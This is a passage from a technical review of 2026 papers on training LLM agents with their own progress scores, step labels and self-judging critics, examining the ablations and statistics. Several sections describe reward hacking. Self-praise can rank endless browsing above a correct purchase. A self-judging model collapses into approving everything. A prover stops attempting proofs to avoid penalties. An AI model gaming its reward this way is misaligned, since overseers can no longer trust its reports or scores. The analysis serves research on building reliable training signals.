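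RetroAgent also claims that its agent adapts rapidly when given several tries. The agent's success rate on WebShop rose from 82.3% on one attempt to 99.0% within three. But the GRPO agent's rate rose from 66.9% to 97.1%, and three independent tries at 66.9% would give 96.4%. Having more chances to succeed is therefore enough to explain most of the improvement.

### Where the 15 points on WebShop come from

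Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, which makes it possible to take the WebShop gain apart:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 ± 1.2% |
| With discounted returns | 74.7 ± 2.7% |
| Also a bonus based on the real outcome | 75.0 ± 3.1% |
| Instead, a bonus based on the model's score | 79.7 ± 3.1% |
| Full method, in-context | 78.9 ± 3.6% |
| Full method, trained | 82.3 ± 1.6% |

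About half of the gain, 7.8 of 15.4 points, comes from discounted returns, the summing over steps described above, which involves no reflection. This summing may help because it favours longer successful visits, which give the agent time to select a colour and a size before it buys.

Adding the model's progress scores brings another 5.0 points. With three runs per version, that difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is only suggestive. The control in the third row makes it more convincing. It kept the formula for R_self but replaced the model's score with the environment's verdict, 1 or 0, and the gain almost vanished, so the formula alone does not explain the gain.

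The model wrote these scores after seeing the outcome and a contrasting attempt, so they were not purely its own opinion. The researchers came closer to testing its opinion alone when they switched off the training of reflections in the trained variant. The model still wrote scores and lessons, but without seeing the outcome or a comparison. Its success rate was 75.8%, 1.1 points higher than with discounted returns alone. On this evidence, self-judgement helped on WebShop when it drew on outside information, through either the prompt or training, and helped very little otherwise.

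The full trained method adds 2.6 points to the 79.7%, which is within the variation between runs. But it beats discounted returns alone by 7.6 points, about four standard errors, so the combination of scores, lessons and trained reflection seems to help.

Some of that lead depends on having lessons in the prompt during the test. Without them, the trained agent's success rate on requests fell to 77.1% and the in-context agent's fell to 76.8%. Zhang and colleagues call these drops minor and conclude that the policy has largely absorbed the feedback. But the trained agent lost 5.2 points of its 7.6-point lead, leaving 2.4 points that can be credited to its weights.

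### Checking the scores and lessons with GPT-4o

To check the quality of the in-context reflections, Zhang and colleagues sampled 800 from WebShop training and had GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, assess the same trajectories. They compared reflections based on a single attempt with reflections based on that attempt and a contrasting one.

To check the progress scores, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same prompt as the agent and treated its answers as correct. Scores from the contrasting pairs agreed with GPT-4o's more closely than scores from reflections on a single attempt. The single-attempt reflections tended to give scores near zero both to attempts that had made some early progress and to complete failures, which is as unhelpful for GRPO as inflated scores would be.

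GPT-4o also looked for invented content, meaning lessons that mention events missing from the trajectory, and estimated how useful each lesson would be:

| | Single attempt | Contrasting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content, after failures | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Invented content, after successes | 15.1% | 11.9% |
| Rated highly useful, after failures | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| Rated highly useful, after successes | 12.2% | 17.6% |

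Even when there was a pair to compare, about one in eight lessons written after a success described something that had not happened. These false lessons are stored in memory like any others, and the usefulness value is slow to remove them.

Another model's check is most trustworthy when it looks for invented content. If a lesson mentions a filter, for example, the trajectory shows whether the agent applied it. GPT-4o can miss invented details or raise false alarms, but anyone can find these errors by reading the trajectory.

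Agreement on the progress scores is weaker evidence. Both models answered the same questions about the same record, so they could agree because they share a prompt or make the same mistakes. If the checklist measures progress poorly, two models can fill it in identically and both scores can be wrong. GPT-4o's ratings of usefulness are predictions about attempts that nobody had made. The researchers also ran a better test by using the lessons. GRPO reached 72.9% with lessons from contrasting pairs and 70.3% with lessons from single attempts. The difference is in the same direction as GPT-4o's ratings but is small compared with the variation between runs.

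### Is there a correct progress score?

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress in tasks like these has no objective ground truth, so nobody can measure the accuracy of a progress score directly. That seems too pessimistic for these benchmarks. WebShop computes the share of requirements that a purchase meets, and a program can count the boxes on their targets in Sokoban. Neither measure captures everything about progress, but comparing progress scores with either would be a more independent check than a second model's opinion.

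Ma and colleagues measured how far an agent's estimates of its own progress differ between attempts that eventually succeed and attempts that fail. Their method, RePro, has the agent estimate its progress as a percentage before each action, then review every step once it knows the outcome. When agents estimated progress without any reward for doing it well, the average gap on WebShop was between −0.01 and 1.86 percentage points, depending on model size, so their estimates barely depended on how the attempt was going. With RePro, the gap in the later estimates was 6, 32 and 19 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively.

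Part of that improvement is automatic, because the model already has access to the result when it writes RePro's later estimates. Writing 100% at every step of a success and 0% at every step of a failure would produce the largest possible gap without measuring progress.

A pilot study in the same paper has a more informative control. The researchers asked two large models to estimate their progress before each action on WebShop. This lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 42.8% to 36.3% and a DeepSeek model's from 57.4% to 53.5%. They then added example trajectories that the same model had annotated with progress estimates after learning the outcome, and success rose to 47.3% and 59.6%. When they replaced the annotations with random percentages and made-up reasons, success was 45.3% and 57.8%. More than half of GPT-5.1's gain came from having examples, and the content of the annotations added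 about two points for each model. RetroAgent has no equivalent test. Shuffling the scores among the failed attempts in each group would provide one, since it would keep the size and spread of the rewards and remove only their connection to the attempts.

In training, Ma and colleagues reward the change in estimated progress from one step to the next. As with the potential-based rewards in the first section, the intermediate values cancel, so an agent gains nothing by staying longer at a high estimate. The reward also doesn't train the tokens of the later estimates. Before this training, the agent learns the format from examples that a DeepSeek model annotated. RePro's best success rates on WebShop were 6.6, 4.7 and 4.7 points higher for the three model sizes than those of agents with the same preparation but no progress rewards.

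Using the level of the agent's running estimate as the reward for each step worked less reliably. Compared with the same agents without this reward, average success on WebShop rose by about 3 points for the two smaller models and fell by 4 for the largest. On ALFWorld, the smallest model lost 13 points.

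## April 2026: verbal guidance at every step, counted as reward

In Self-Guide, which Wang and colleagues released in April 2026, the model judges its progress before every action, rather than after the episode ends as in RetroAgent. Each judgement can therefore influence the next action, and it also counts as reward during training.

### A reason and a label before each action

At each step, the program prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains the task and the record of the attempt so far, and the model replies in two lines, with a brief reason and a label of positive, neutral or negative. The program copies both lines into a second prompt, and the model chooses an action. For example, if the shopping agent has just opened the page for a pair of sneakers that costs 120 dollars, it might write that the price is over the 90-dollar limit and label the step negative. With that remark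 in its context, it is more likely to go back than to press Buy.

The labels involve some guesswork. A step can count as positive if it gathers information that the agent uses later, but the model writes the label before those later steps happen.

For training, a program adds up the labels' values rₜ (+0.1, 0 or −0.1) over the whole episode:

R = R_ext + λ(u) Σ rₜ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on u, the stage of training.

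The formula merges the step labels into one number per episode, and GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage. The labels therefore help to rank episodes against each other but don't determine which steps the update reinforces, although Wang and colleagues describe this as credit for individual steps. If the third step was a mistake and the model labelled it negative, the update still makes that step more likely as long as the episode's reward was above its group's average.

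### When self-praise outweighs success

Adding up labels favours long episodes. In the example from the first section, with λ at 1 and success worth 1, a visit that uses all 15 steps without a purchase earns 1.5 if the model praises every step, and a correct purchase in four praised steps earns 1.4. Call these attempts A and B, and add two attempts, C and D, that buy the wrong product and whose labels add up to 0.1 and 0. These are the advantages under GRPO:

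| Attempt | External reward only | With labels, success pays 1 | With labels, success pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 15 steps, no purchase, all praised | −0.58 | +1.07 | −0.35 |
| B: correct purchase in 4 steps, all praised | +1.73 | +0.93 | +1.72 |
| C: wrong product | −0.58 | −0.93 | −0.67 |
| D: wrong product | −0.58 | −1.07 | −0.70 |

In the middle column, training reinforces the endless browsing more strongly than the correct purchase.

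If success is worth 1, a failed episode earns more reward than a successful one when its net count of positive labels (positive minus negative) is higher by more than 10/λ. On WebShop, that would take positive labels at almost every step. A failed episode could collect up to 5 points on ALFWorld, which allows 50 steps, and up to 3 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that allows 30.

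The paper doesn't make clear whether the middle column or the last one applies. It gives the external reward as "typically" 1 for success and describes no rescaling of either term. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the order of the rewards in a group, because it scales them all by the same factor. However, Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on verl-agent, the training software released with GiGPO. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced GiGPO, gives a reward of 10 for success on ALFWorld and WebShop and deducts 0.1 for an invalid action. *VH-GPO* (2026) uses the same values.

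If Self-Guide kept the reward of 10 for success, positive labels could not raise a failure above a success, because even 50 of them are worth only 5. The labels would still decide the ranking when all attempts fail or all succeed. Among successes, a correct purchase made in 15 positively labelled steps earns 1.1 points more than one made in four such steps, regardless of the reward for success, so training would favour taking more steps.

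### Four phases of trust

Wang and colleagues change the weight λ over 100 training steps, each of which is an update to the model and not an action in the shop:

| Training steps | Weight λ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 0 | The model learns to write and use guidance from the external reward, without training on its own early misjudgements |
| 40 to 50 | Rises to 1 | A gradual change gives the policy time to adjust to the new reward |
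| 50 to 70 | 1 | The labels separate attempts that the external reward leaves tied |
| 70 to 80 | Falls towards 0 | The labels are not a potential-based reward, so keeping them could pull the final policy away from the task |

The self-written reward is therefore at full weight for only a fifth of training, which limits the danger in the worked example. With success worth 1, attempt A scores higher than attempt B only when λ is above 0.91, from roughly training step 49 to 71. The period is longer in ALFWorld, from about step 43 to 77, because a fully praised 50-step failure scores higher than a fully praised 10-step success once λ passes 0.25.

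In the first phase, the model gets no direct reward for writing "positive", but the label could still become more common. If successful attempts contain more positive labels than failed ones, GRPO reinforces those labels along with everything else in the successful attempts. The paper does not report how the mix of labels changed during training, so it is unclear whether the model became more generous in this phase or later.

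### How much comes from the text and how much from the reward

The experiments cover three models. Each trained with GRPO alone, with guidance as text only, and with guidance as both text and reward. These are the success rates:

| Model and task | GRPO | Text only | Text and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ScienceWorld | 42.6% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
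| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 32.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 86.7% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 71.9% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 83.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 64.0% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 65.6% | 76.6% | 80.5% |

For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the text accounts for 17.2 of the 24.3 points gained and the reward for the other 7.1. Averaged over all nine rows, the text adds 8.2 points and the reward another 4.1, so two thirds of Self-Guide's benefit comes from advice that isn't counted as reward.

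Wang and colleagues give one figure per cell, with no measure of spread, and do not mention repeated runs. All the ALFWorld and WebShop success rates in the table are whole multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test had 128 episodes. If so, the reward's 0.8-point gain for Qwen3-4B on WebShop is one more successful episode, and the 7.1-point gain for Qwen3-1.7B is nine. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* repeats each run three times and reports a standard deviation of 3.7 points for GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points. A gain of 17.2 points is well beyond that, but one of 7.1 is not. The reward's improvement in all nine rows is better evidence that it helps, since this would happen by chance only about once in 500 times if each row were a coin toss.

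The 32.0% baseline also looks low. In the GiGPO experiments, GRPO reached 56.8% on WebShop after 150 training steps with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a slightly smaller and older model. Qwen3-1.7B reached about the same score with the full Self-Guide method after 100 steps. The models differ, so this is only a hint, but part of the gain may come from faster learning rather than a better final result.

The text may help because it reminds the agent of earlier steps, rather than because it contains a judgement. On WebShop, the prompt for choosing an action shows only the most recent steps (two in the GiGPO settings, which Wang and colleagues adapted), while the prompt for guidance contains the whole attempt. The written reason can therefore bring back facts the agent would otherwise no longer see, such as a product it rejected five steps earlier. Replacing the guidance with a plain summary of the earlier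 steps would separate the effect of memory from that of judgement.

Before any training, guidance helped much more on ALFWorld than on WebShop. Compared with ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model reasons before it acts, it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.3% to 58.6% on ALFWorld but only from 11.3% to 17.6% on WebShop. The researchers sorted the failed episodes by type of error. On ALFWorld, guidance cut the share of failures with repetitive loops from 90.0% to 38.5%. On WebShop, the share in which the agent made a purchase before selecting any required option fell from 69.1% to 21.6%, but the share in which it typed the same search at least three times rose from 17.5% to 67.8%. The untrained agents kept searching after being warned off bad purchases, and a labeller that scores too leniently would give these failures too much reward during training.

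### Starting the reward earlier or keeping it longer

To test the schedule, Wang and colleagues varied it for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop:

| Use of guidance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 32.0% |
| Text, and full reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Text only | 49.2% |
| Text and reward, without the final reduction | 53.2% |
| Text and reward, full schedule | 56.3% |

Counting the labels at full weight from the start gave a result 9.5 points lower than not counting them at all. Introducing them at step 15 or 25 also gave worse results than waiting until step 40. The researchers conclude that early labels are too unreliable to train on. That is plausible, but an earlier start may also mean more training on the self-written reward, and the extra training could have caused the harm. The agent may also have learned to browse and label its own steps as good. The average episode length and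 the share of positive labels in the 39.7% run would show whether it did.

The researchers report no start later than step 40, although results were still improving as they started later. The final reduction gains 3.1 points, or about four purchases out of 128, which is too few to show that it matters.

Changing the training algorithm made a bigger difference than Self-Guide did. With DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B reached 72.2% on WebShop without any guidance, 40 points above GRPO. The paper reports the DAPO run in epochs and the GRPO run in steps, so the two may not have had equal training. Adding guidance as text and reward raised DAPO's score to 78.1%. In its original form, DAPO discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, so it addresses the problem of tied attempts, as the labels do, but without a judge. Self-Guide's smaller gain here may mean that the two methods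 overlap.

### Guidance from a larger model

One remedy for poor early labels is to train the labeller beforehand. Wang and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The student labelled a step using only the record up to that point. The teacher, which had the whole attempt and its outcome in context, gave the label a score of about +0.8 if it was right, +0.2 if it was one place off, and −0.8 if the student had confused positive with negative.

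The student improved by the teacher's standard, but in reinforcement learning its labels made training unstable when used as a reward and brought no lasting gain when used as text. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed set of attempts the student had learned from and the new attempts a changing policy produces. This explanation fits the results of RISE, where models judged their work better after practising on their own current solutions.

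The scoring may also have taught the student to write "neutral" when it was unsure. Suppose a step has a 50% chance of being positive, 20% of being neutral and 30% of being negative. Writing "positive" then scores 0.4 + 0.04 − 0.24 = 0.20 on average, while "neutral" scores 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, even though it is the least likely to be right. Neutral labels count as zero reward, so they cannot distinguish one attempt from another. The paper does not report how often the student used each label.

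Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy and its guidance must improve together during training, but their experiment shows only that one labeller trained in advance did not help. They did not have the larger model label new attempts during training, which would have avoided the mismatch.

### Does trust follow competence?

The training process doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels, so λ starts to rise at step 40 however good or bad they are. Wang and colleagues sum up the schedule as "trust follows competence" and write that the reward comes in only after the guidance has proved reliable enough, but they assumed that reliability when they set the step counts.

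The closest thing to a measurement is in the paper's appendix. The researchers fixed the policy of Qwen3-1.7B as it stood at step 40 of WebShop training and paired it with guidance from three stages of training:

| Source of the guidance | Average WebShop score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 39.8 | 18.0% |
| Step 40 | 51.2 | 25.0% |
| Step 80 | 60.5 | 27.0% |

Since the policy stayed the same, the improvement must come from the guidance or from chance (the paper doesn't give the number of test episodes). But this only tests how well the text works as advice. If a model wrote excellent reasons but labeled every step positive, its guidance would do well on this test and still be worthless as a reward. Step 80 also comes after the period in which positive labels earned reward, so the advice could have improved while the labels became inflated.

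Comparing the labels with human ones would test them more directly. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at tasks such as web research and customer service, on almost the same three-point scale. Two people labelled each attempt separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Qwen3-4B, one of the models in the Self-Guide experiments, matched the human labels on 55.9% of steps without special training. Calling every step positive would have matched about 63%, judging by the published shares of each label. The best of the 20 models tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, reached 81.6%.

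Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two stronger models and found that both gave too many positive labels, often to neutral steps. Failed attempts were also longer than successful ones on three of the four sets of tasks. Because Self-Guide adds up its step labels, an agent that slightly overpraises each step will tend to give its failures the larger bonus. In a separate test, five models each used their step labels to pick the best of eight attempts, and all five did better by the share of positive steps than by the number. Self-Guide could use the average label instead of the sum. Fifteen positive steps would then add the same 0.1 as four, and the bonus could no longer exceed the reward for success.

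Labels can also be checked against later outcomes. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, stopped coding agents a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 100 software tasks and had the same underlying model estimate the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell from 67% after a quarter of the work to 47% after three quarters, while the actual success rate was 35%. For all three models tested, estimates fell about as low for attempts that went on to succeed as for those that failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. The drop in confidence therefore doesn't show that the models were getting better at telling the two apart.

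Self-Guide's training already generates the data for a similar test. In a group with both successes and failures, the trainer could compare the labels from the first four steps of each attempt and count how often a successful attempt had better labels than a failed one. A result near 50% would mean that these labels don't help predict success. Using the same number of steps from every attempt keeps length from affecting the comparison. Raising λ only after this figure passed a set level would make trust in the labels depend on how well they predict success.

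Testing a single label takes more work. A researcher could restore the shop to its state just before a step, have the agent attempt the rest of the task 100 times, and then do the same from the state just after it. If the success rate rises from 30% to 45%, the step deserved a positive label, at least for this policy.

*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), from the same month, adds a check against outcomes to the reward. The model judges each action after the attempt is over, and each judgement counts as +1 or −1. A further reward depends on how well the average judgement agrees with the environment's score. Praising a failed attempt can still earn the model some reward, but it reduces the reward for agreement.

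## May to October 2026: one model as both performer and judge

RetroAgent and Self-Guide use one network both to act and to judge, and include an external reward in the total reward. Between May and October 2026, three groups examined how useful a model's verdicts are when the judge changes along with the policy. One group's model collapsed until the researchers added safeguards, another group found the verdicts useless as a reward, and the third reported gains.

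### Two ways for the reward to rise

Suppose a model writes ten answers and approves four of them, for an average reward of 0.4. It can raise the average to 0.7 either by writing better answers, so that three more deserve approval, or by approving three more of the answers it already writes.

Let θ stand for the model's weights, π(y) for the probability that it writes answer y, and R(y) for the reward it gives that answer. The average reward is J = Σ π(y) R(y). If both π and R depend on θ, the product rule gives

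∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y)

The sum with ∇π makes answers more likely if the judge already rates them highly. The sum with ∇R raises the ratings of answers the model already tends to write. With a frozen judge, ∇R is zero, so the reward can rise only if the model writes answers that the judge rates more highly.

Ordinary GRPO leaves out the sum containing ∇R because it treats rewards as fixed numbers. But when the same weights produce both answers and verdicts, an update meant to change the answers can also change the verdicts. If the trainer also rewards favourable verdicts, the model directly learns to judge leniently, as in Africa and Ting's lemma, where giving the top grade always earns the most reward.

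### Always-yes collapse

In May 2026, Dash and colleagues tested this with the checklist rewards of *Soft-SVeRL*, which are based on the share of a request's requirements that the judge considers met. They started with Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and 56,339 training requests. A DeepSeek model wrote the checklists in advance, usually with five to eight items each. The researchers measured real progress with IFEval, a set of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check.

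Splitting the judgement into items makes it less noisy. If the errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K). With seven items, the standard deviation is at most 0.19, compared with up to 0.5 for a single verdict on the whole response. However, averaging doesn't help if the judge scores every item too high, which is the error that self-judging encourages.

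When one set of weights wrote and judged the responses without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge says yes to almost every item whether or not the response meets it. They identify two causes:

- **Shared blind spots.** The responses that come most easily to the model are also the ones it is most likely to overrate. A judge may therefore look accurate on a fixed test set and still be unreliable on the policy's own output.
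- **Shared updates.** Writing better responses and judging more leniently both raise the reward, and nothing in the training objective favours the better responses.

Another of their experiments used a fixed copy of the starting model as judge. After 200 steps the score was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. Since this judge had the same blind spots as the policy and training on its verdicts did no harm, the damage seems to come mainly from updating the judge, although the run that collapsed lasted twice as long.

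Full collapse alone would not explain a 19-point fall, because once a judge approves everything, all attempts earn the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal. The score probably fell before that, while the judge was approving some bad responses and rejecting others. These runs also had no penalty for drifting from a reference copy, so nothing kept the model near its starting point.

### Four remedies

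Dash and colleagues first had the judge vote several times on each item. An item passes if at least 75% of the votes are yes, which means all three votes out of three, or at least six out of eight. Suppose the model says yes to a satisfied item 90% of the time and to an unmet one 30% of the time, with independent votes. Three votes would then pass 73% of satisfied items and 3% of unmet ones, while eight votes would pass 96% and 1%. More votes reduce random errors like these, but they don't help if the model consistently misreads an item.

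The researchers also trained the model as a judge on labelled examples, each with a request, a response, a checklist item and the correct verdict. These are the only verdicts in the scheme that come from outside the model, so they tie "yes" to a standard that the model's own tendencies can't change.

The labelled examples come from a fixed collection, but the policy's mistakes change during training, so the trainer adds examples from the policy's recent responses. It labels an example "yes" if at least 75% of the votes are yes and "no" if at most 37.5% are, and leaves out the rest. Because these labels come from the model's own votes, replaying the examples can also reinforce the model's confident mistakes.

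Finally, the trainer penalises yes votes on responses that failed at least one item. The full objective is

J = J_answers + λ_v J_judging − λ_p J_yes

where J_answers is the reward for the responses, J_judging the reward for matching the labels, and J_yes the rate of yes votes on failed responses. λ_v and λ_p are weights.

The penalty can fall on correct yes votes as well as wrong ones. For example, a response that names Paris in exactly three bullets but uses the forbidden word "travel" fails, so the selection rule applies the penalty to every item that received a yes vote, including the two requirements the response met. A response that the judge wrongly approves in full escapes the penalty. The penalty can therefore slow a drift towards leniency, but it would stop working if the judge came to approve every response in full.

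Each version below trained for 100 steps:

| Self-judge | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

The total gain of 3.1 points is about 17 of the 541 requests, and each step between versions is about four requests. The researchers tried several learning rates and published the best run for each setting, which tends to exaggerate small differences.

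The gain also may not come from the self-written reward. The labelled examples teach the model to recognise when a response meets a requirement, and in the mathematics experiments described earlier, training a model to judge solutions made it better at solving problems, even without any reward for its own solutions. Comparing the full method with training on J_judging alone would show how much the self-written reward adds.

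### Against external judges and exact rules

The same paper contains results for larger external judges, the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and for a reward computed by exact rules. The runs had different lengths:

| Source of the reward | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised self-judge | 77.0% | – | – |
| Fixed copy of the starting model | – | 73.8% | – |
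| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | – | 87.2% | 88.9% |

The 77.0% score therefore comes from a run one-fifth as long as those that scored 84.2%, 85.0% and 88.9%. The runs with external judges had made most of their gains by step 200, so training beyond that point could explain only part of their lead. Their scores at step 100 are unknown.

The run was also too short to show whether the remedies prevent the collapse, which appeared over 400 steps. A score that is still rising at step 100 could fall later. Dash and colleagues list longer training and larger models as future work.

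The external judges made many errors. On responses from the starting model, GPT-OSS-20B approved 87% of satisfied items and 28% of unmet ones, a difference of 0.59, which Rad and colleagues call J. When the same judge gave one verdict on a whole response, it approved 48% of correct responses and 34% of faulty ones, a difference of 0.14. This smaller difference still raised the IFEval score to 80.8%, consistent with Rad and colleagues' finding that any positive difference can be enough.

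### A critic that caught every violation and taught nothing

In July 2026, Li and Shi reached a more negative conclusion about self-judging. Their *RLVP* trains agents with a program that penalises rule-breaking actions, such as repeating a request that a customer has just refused. In an appendix, they replaced the program with a critic that was the same model as the policy.

The test used customer-service tasks and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that almost always failed, so the outcome gave it nothing to learn from. The program and the critic used the same scheme, in which each flagged action earned a penalty and nothing earned a bonus. One version of the critic changed with the policy and another stayed frozen. These are averages over three runs, late in training:

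| Source of the penalty | Flags that were correct | Violations caught | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 100% | 100% | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic, changing with the policy | 94% | 100% | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Critic, frozen | 94% | 100% | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

Both critics caught every violation, but neither improved the policy. Because the frozen critic failed in the same way, Li and Shi rule out the critic's changing standards as the cause. They blame its false positives, which made up about 6% of its flags. A false positive here is a flagged action that was not a violation, whereas in the earlier experiments it was bad work that a judge approved.

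The paper describes the program as decisive in every run, but its averages contradict this. A success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47 over three runs is possible only if one run had a rate of about 1 and the other two about 0, so the program led to success in just one run. The violation figures likewise imply that one run had about 1.0 violations per episode, no better than with the critics, and two had almost none.

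The difference in task success is weak evidence against the critics, because if every run had a one-in-three chance of success regardless of the source of the penalty, all six critic runs would still fail about 9% of the time. The difference in violations is stronger evidence, since the program nearly eliminated them in two of three runs and the critics did so in none of six.

It is also odd that having 6% of flags wrong should prevent all learning. If the wrong flags fell at random, the other 94% should still have made violations less common. The wrong flags may instead have fallen on the few actions that mattered most. When a policy rarely takes the right step, a few wrong flags can punish most of its attempts at it. Adding random false flags to the program's penalties until they made up 6% of the total would test whether the error rate alone prevents learning, but the appendix reports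 no such run.

The penalty-only scheme is fragile. Elsewhere in the paper, penalties without reward made a theorem-proving model stop attempting proofs in all three runs, because it could avoid errors by attempting nothing. Li and Shi advise combining penalties with an outcome reward and credit for the correct action. The critic test left out credit for correct actions, and the outcome reward helped little because nearly every attempt failed.

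They ran a second test on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline-service conversations, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The hard part is working out what the customer wants, which no simple rule captures. The critic had an F1 score of 0.63 at detecting failed attempts that had broken no rule, compared with 0.23 for a set of hand-written rules. (F1 combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its failure predictions that are correct.) However, a critic that always predicted failure would also score 0.63 if 46% of the attempts had failed, and the appendix doesn't give that share.

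When Li and Shi used the critic's judgements as the training reward, the agent's task reward went from 0.01 to 0.00 over 20 rounds. It rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the hand-written rules. They conclude that a critic that is the same model as the agent is useful for diagnosing failures but not for training.

The critic also missed most violations that depended on an earlier step, such as overwriting a file without first reading it, though it caught those that were obvious from the text. Neither stating the rules in the prompt nor using a larger critic fixed this.

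### AudioRSI: compare attempts and refresh the critic

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, reported in October that self-judgement did help. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text, to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program gives 1 point for the correct choice and 1 for the correct format.
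3. A copy of the model listens to the recording and compares the reasoning in each answer with that in the other seven. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the self-written reward.
4. GRPO updates the policy on the sum of these rewards, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.
5. After every 200 updates, the current policy replaces the critic, unless it answers fewer questions correctly than the critic does.

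The design limits the harm a bad critic can do. A wrong answer earns at most 1 point from the comparisons, and a right answer earns at least 1 point for being right, so the critic can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one in the same format. The critic matters most when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong.

Comparing answers also prevents a lenient critic from raising the average reward. If the critic is consistent, every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the self-written reward always averages 0.5. A critic that always preferred whichever answer came first would give every answer the same score, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. The critic's weights are refreshed only every 200 updates, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing the critic in between.

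The check before each refresh is weaker than it sounds. It uses the current training batch, which contains only eight questions.

These are the scores on MMAU, a separate test of 1,000 questions:

| Training | MMAU score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers and format only | 74.6% |
| Frozen critic from another model | 75.1% |
| Self-critic, refreshed every 50 updates | 74.6% |
| Self-critic, refreshed every 100 updates | 75.6% |
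| Self-critic, refreshed every 200 updates | 76.1% |
| Self-critic, refreshed every 500 updates | 76.0% |
| Self-critic, refreshed every 1,000 updates | 75.1% |

At best, the model trained with the self-critic answered 15 more of the 1,000 test questions correctly than the model trained without a critic. The researchers trained each version only once, and chance could produce a difference of this size. They also used this same test to choose the interval of 200.

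The self-critic also beat training without a critic on three other tests, by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points. These results are cleaner evidence because the interval was not tuned on those tests. The gains on all four tests suggest that the self-critic helped a little, but they all come from the same pair of training runs.

The evidence that refreshing the critic matters is weaker. The scores peak at a moderate interval, which fits Fan and colleagues' account that a critic becomes unstable if it changes too often and outdated if it changes too rarely. But the scores differ by at most 1.5 points. The frozen critic was also a different model, which may explain its lower score.

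Evidence that the reasoning improved is mixed. Three people checked only four cases and agreed with the critic's preference in all of them. GPT-4o Audio preferred the new model's reasoning to that of the model trained without a critic in 74.7% of 1,000 comparisons, but it scores only 62.5% on MMAU itself and may favor confident wording. Phrases that explicitly justify the answer, such as "therefore the answer", appeared in 22.2% of the new model's responses, up from 3.5%. Similar phrases became more common before the collapse of RLME, whose only reward was the model's own verdict. Accuracy in *AudioRSI* did not collapse over the 6,400 updates, probably because correct answers kept earning a separate reward.

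The critic is also expensive. It makes 56 comparisons for every eight answers, and the paper doesn't compare the methods at equal computing cost.

### Do the results conflict?

The three experiments differ in almost everything except that a model judged its own work:

| | Dash and colleagues, no safeguards | Li and Shi, customer service | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Requests with several requirements | Service tasks the model almost always fails | Multiple-choice questions about recordings |
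| Self-judgement | Yes or no to each item | Penalty for each flagged action | Comparison with seven other answers |
| Judge's weights | Change with the policy | Change in one version, frozen in the other | Refreshed every 200 updates |
| External reward | None | Almost always zero | Correct answer, at equal weight |
| Result | Down 18.8 points | No improvement | Up 1.5 points |

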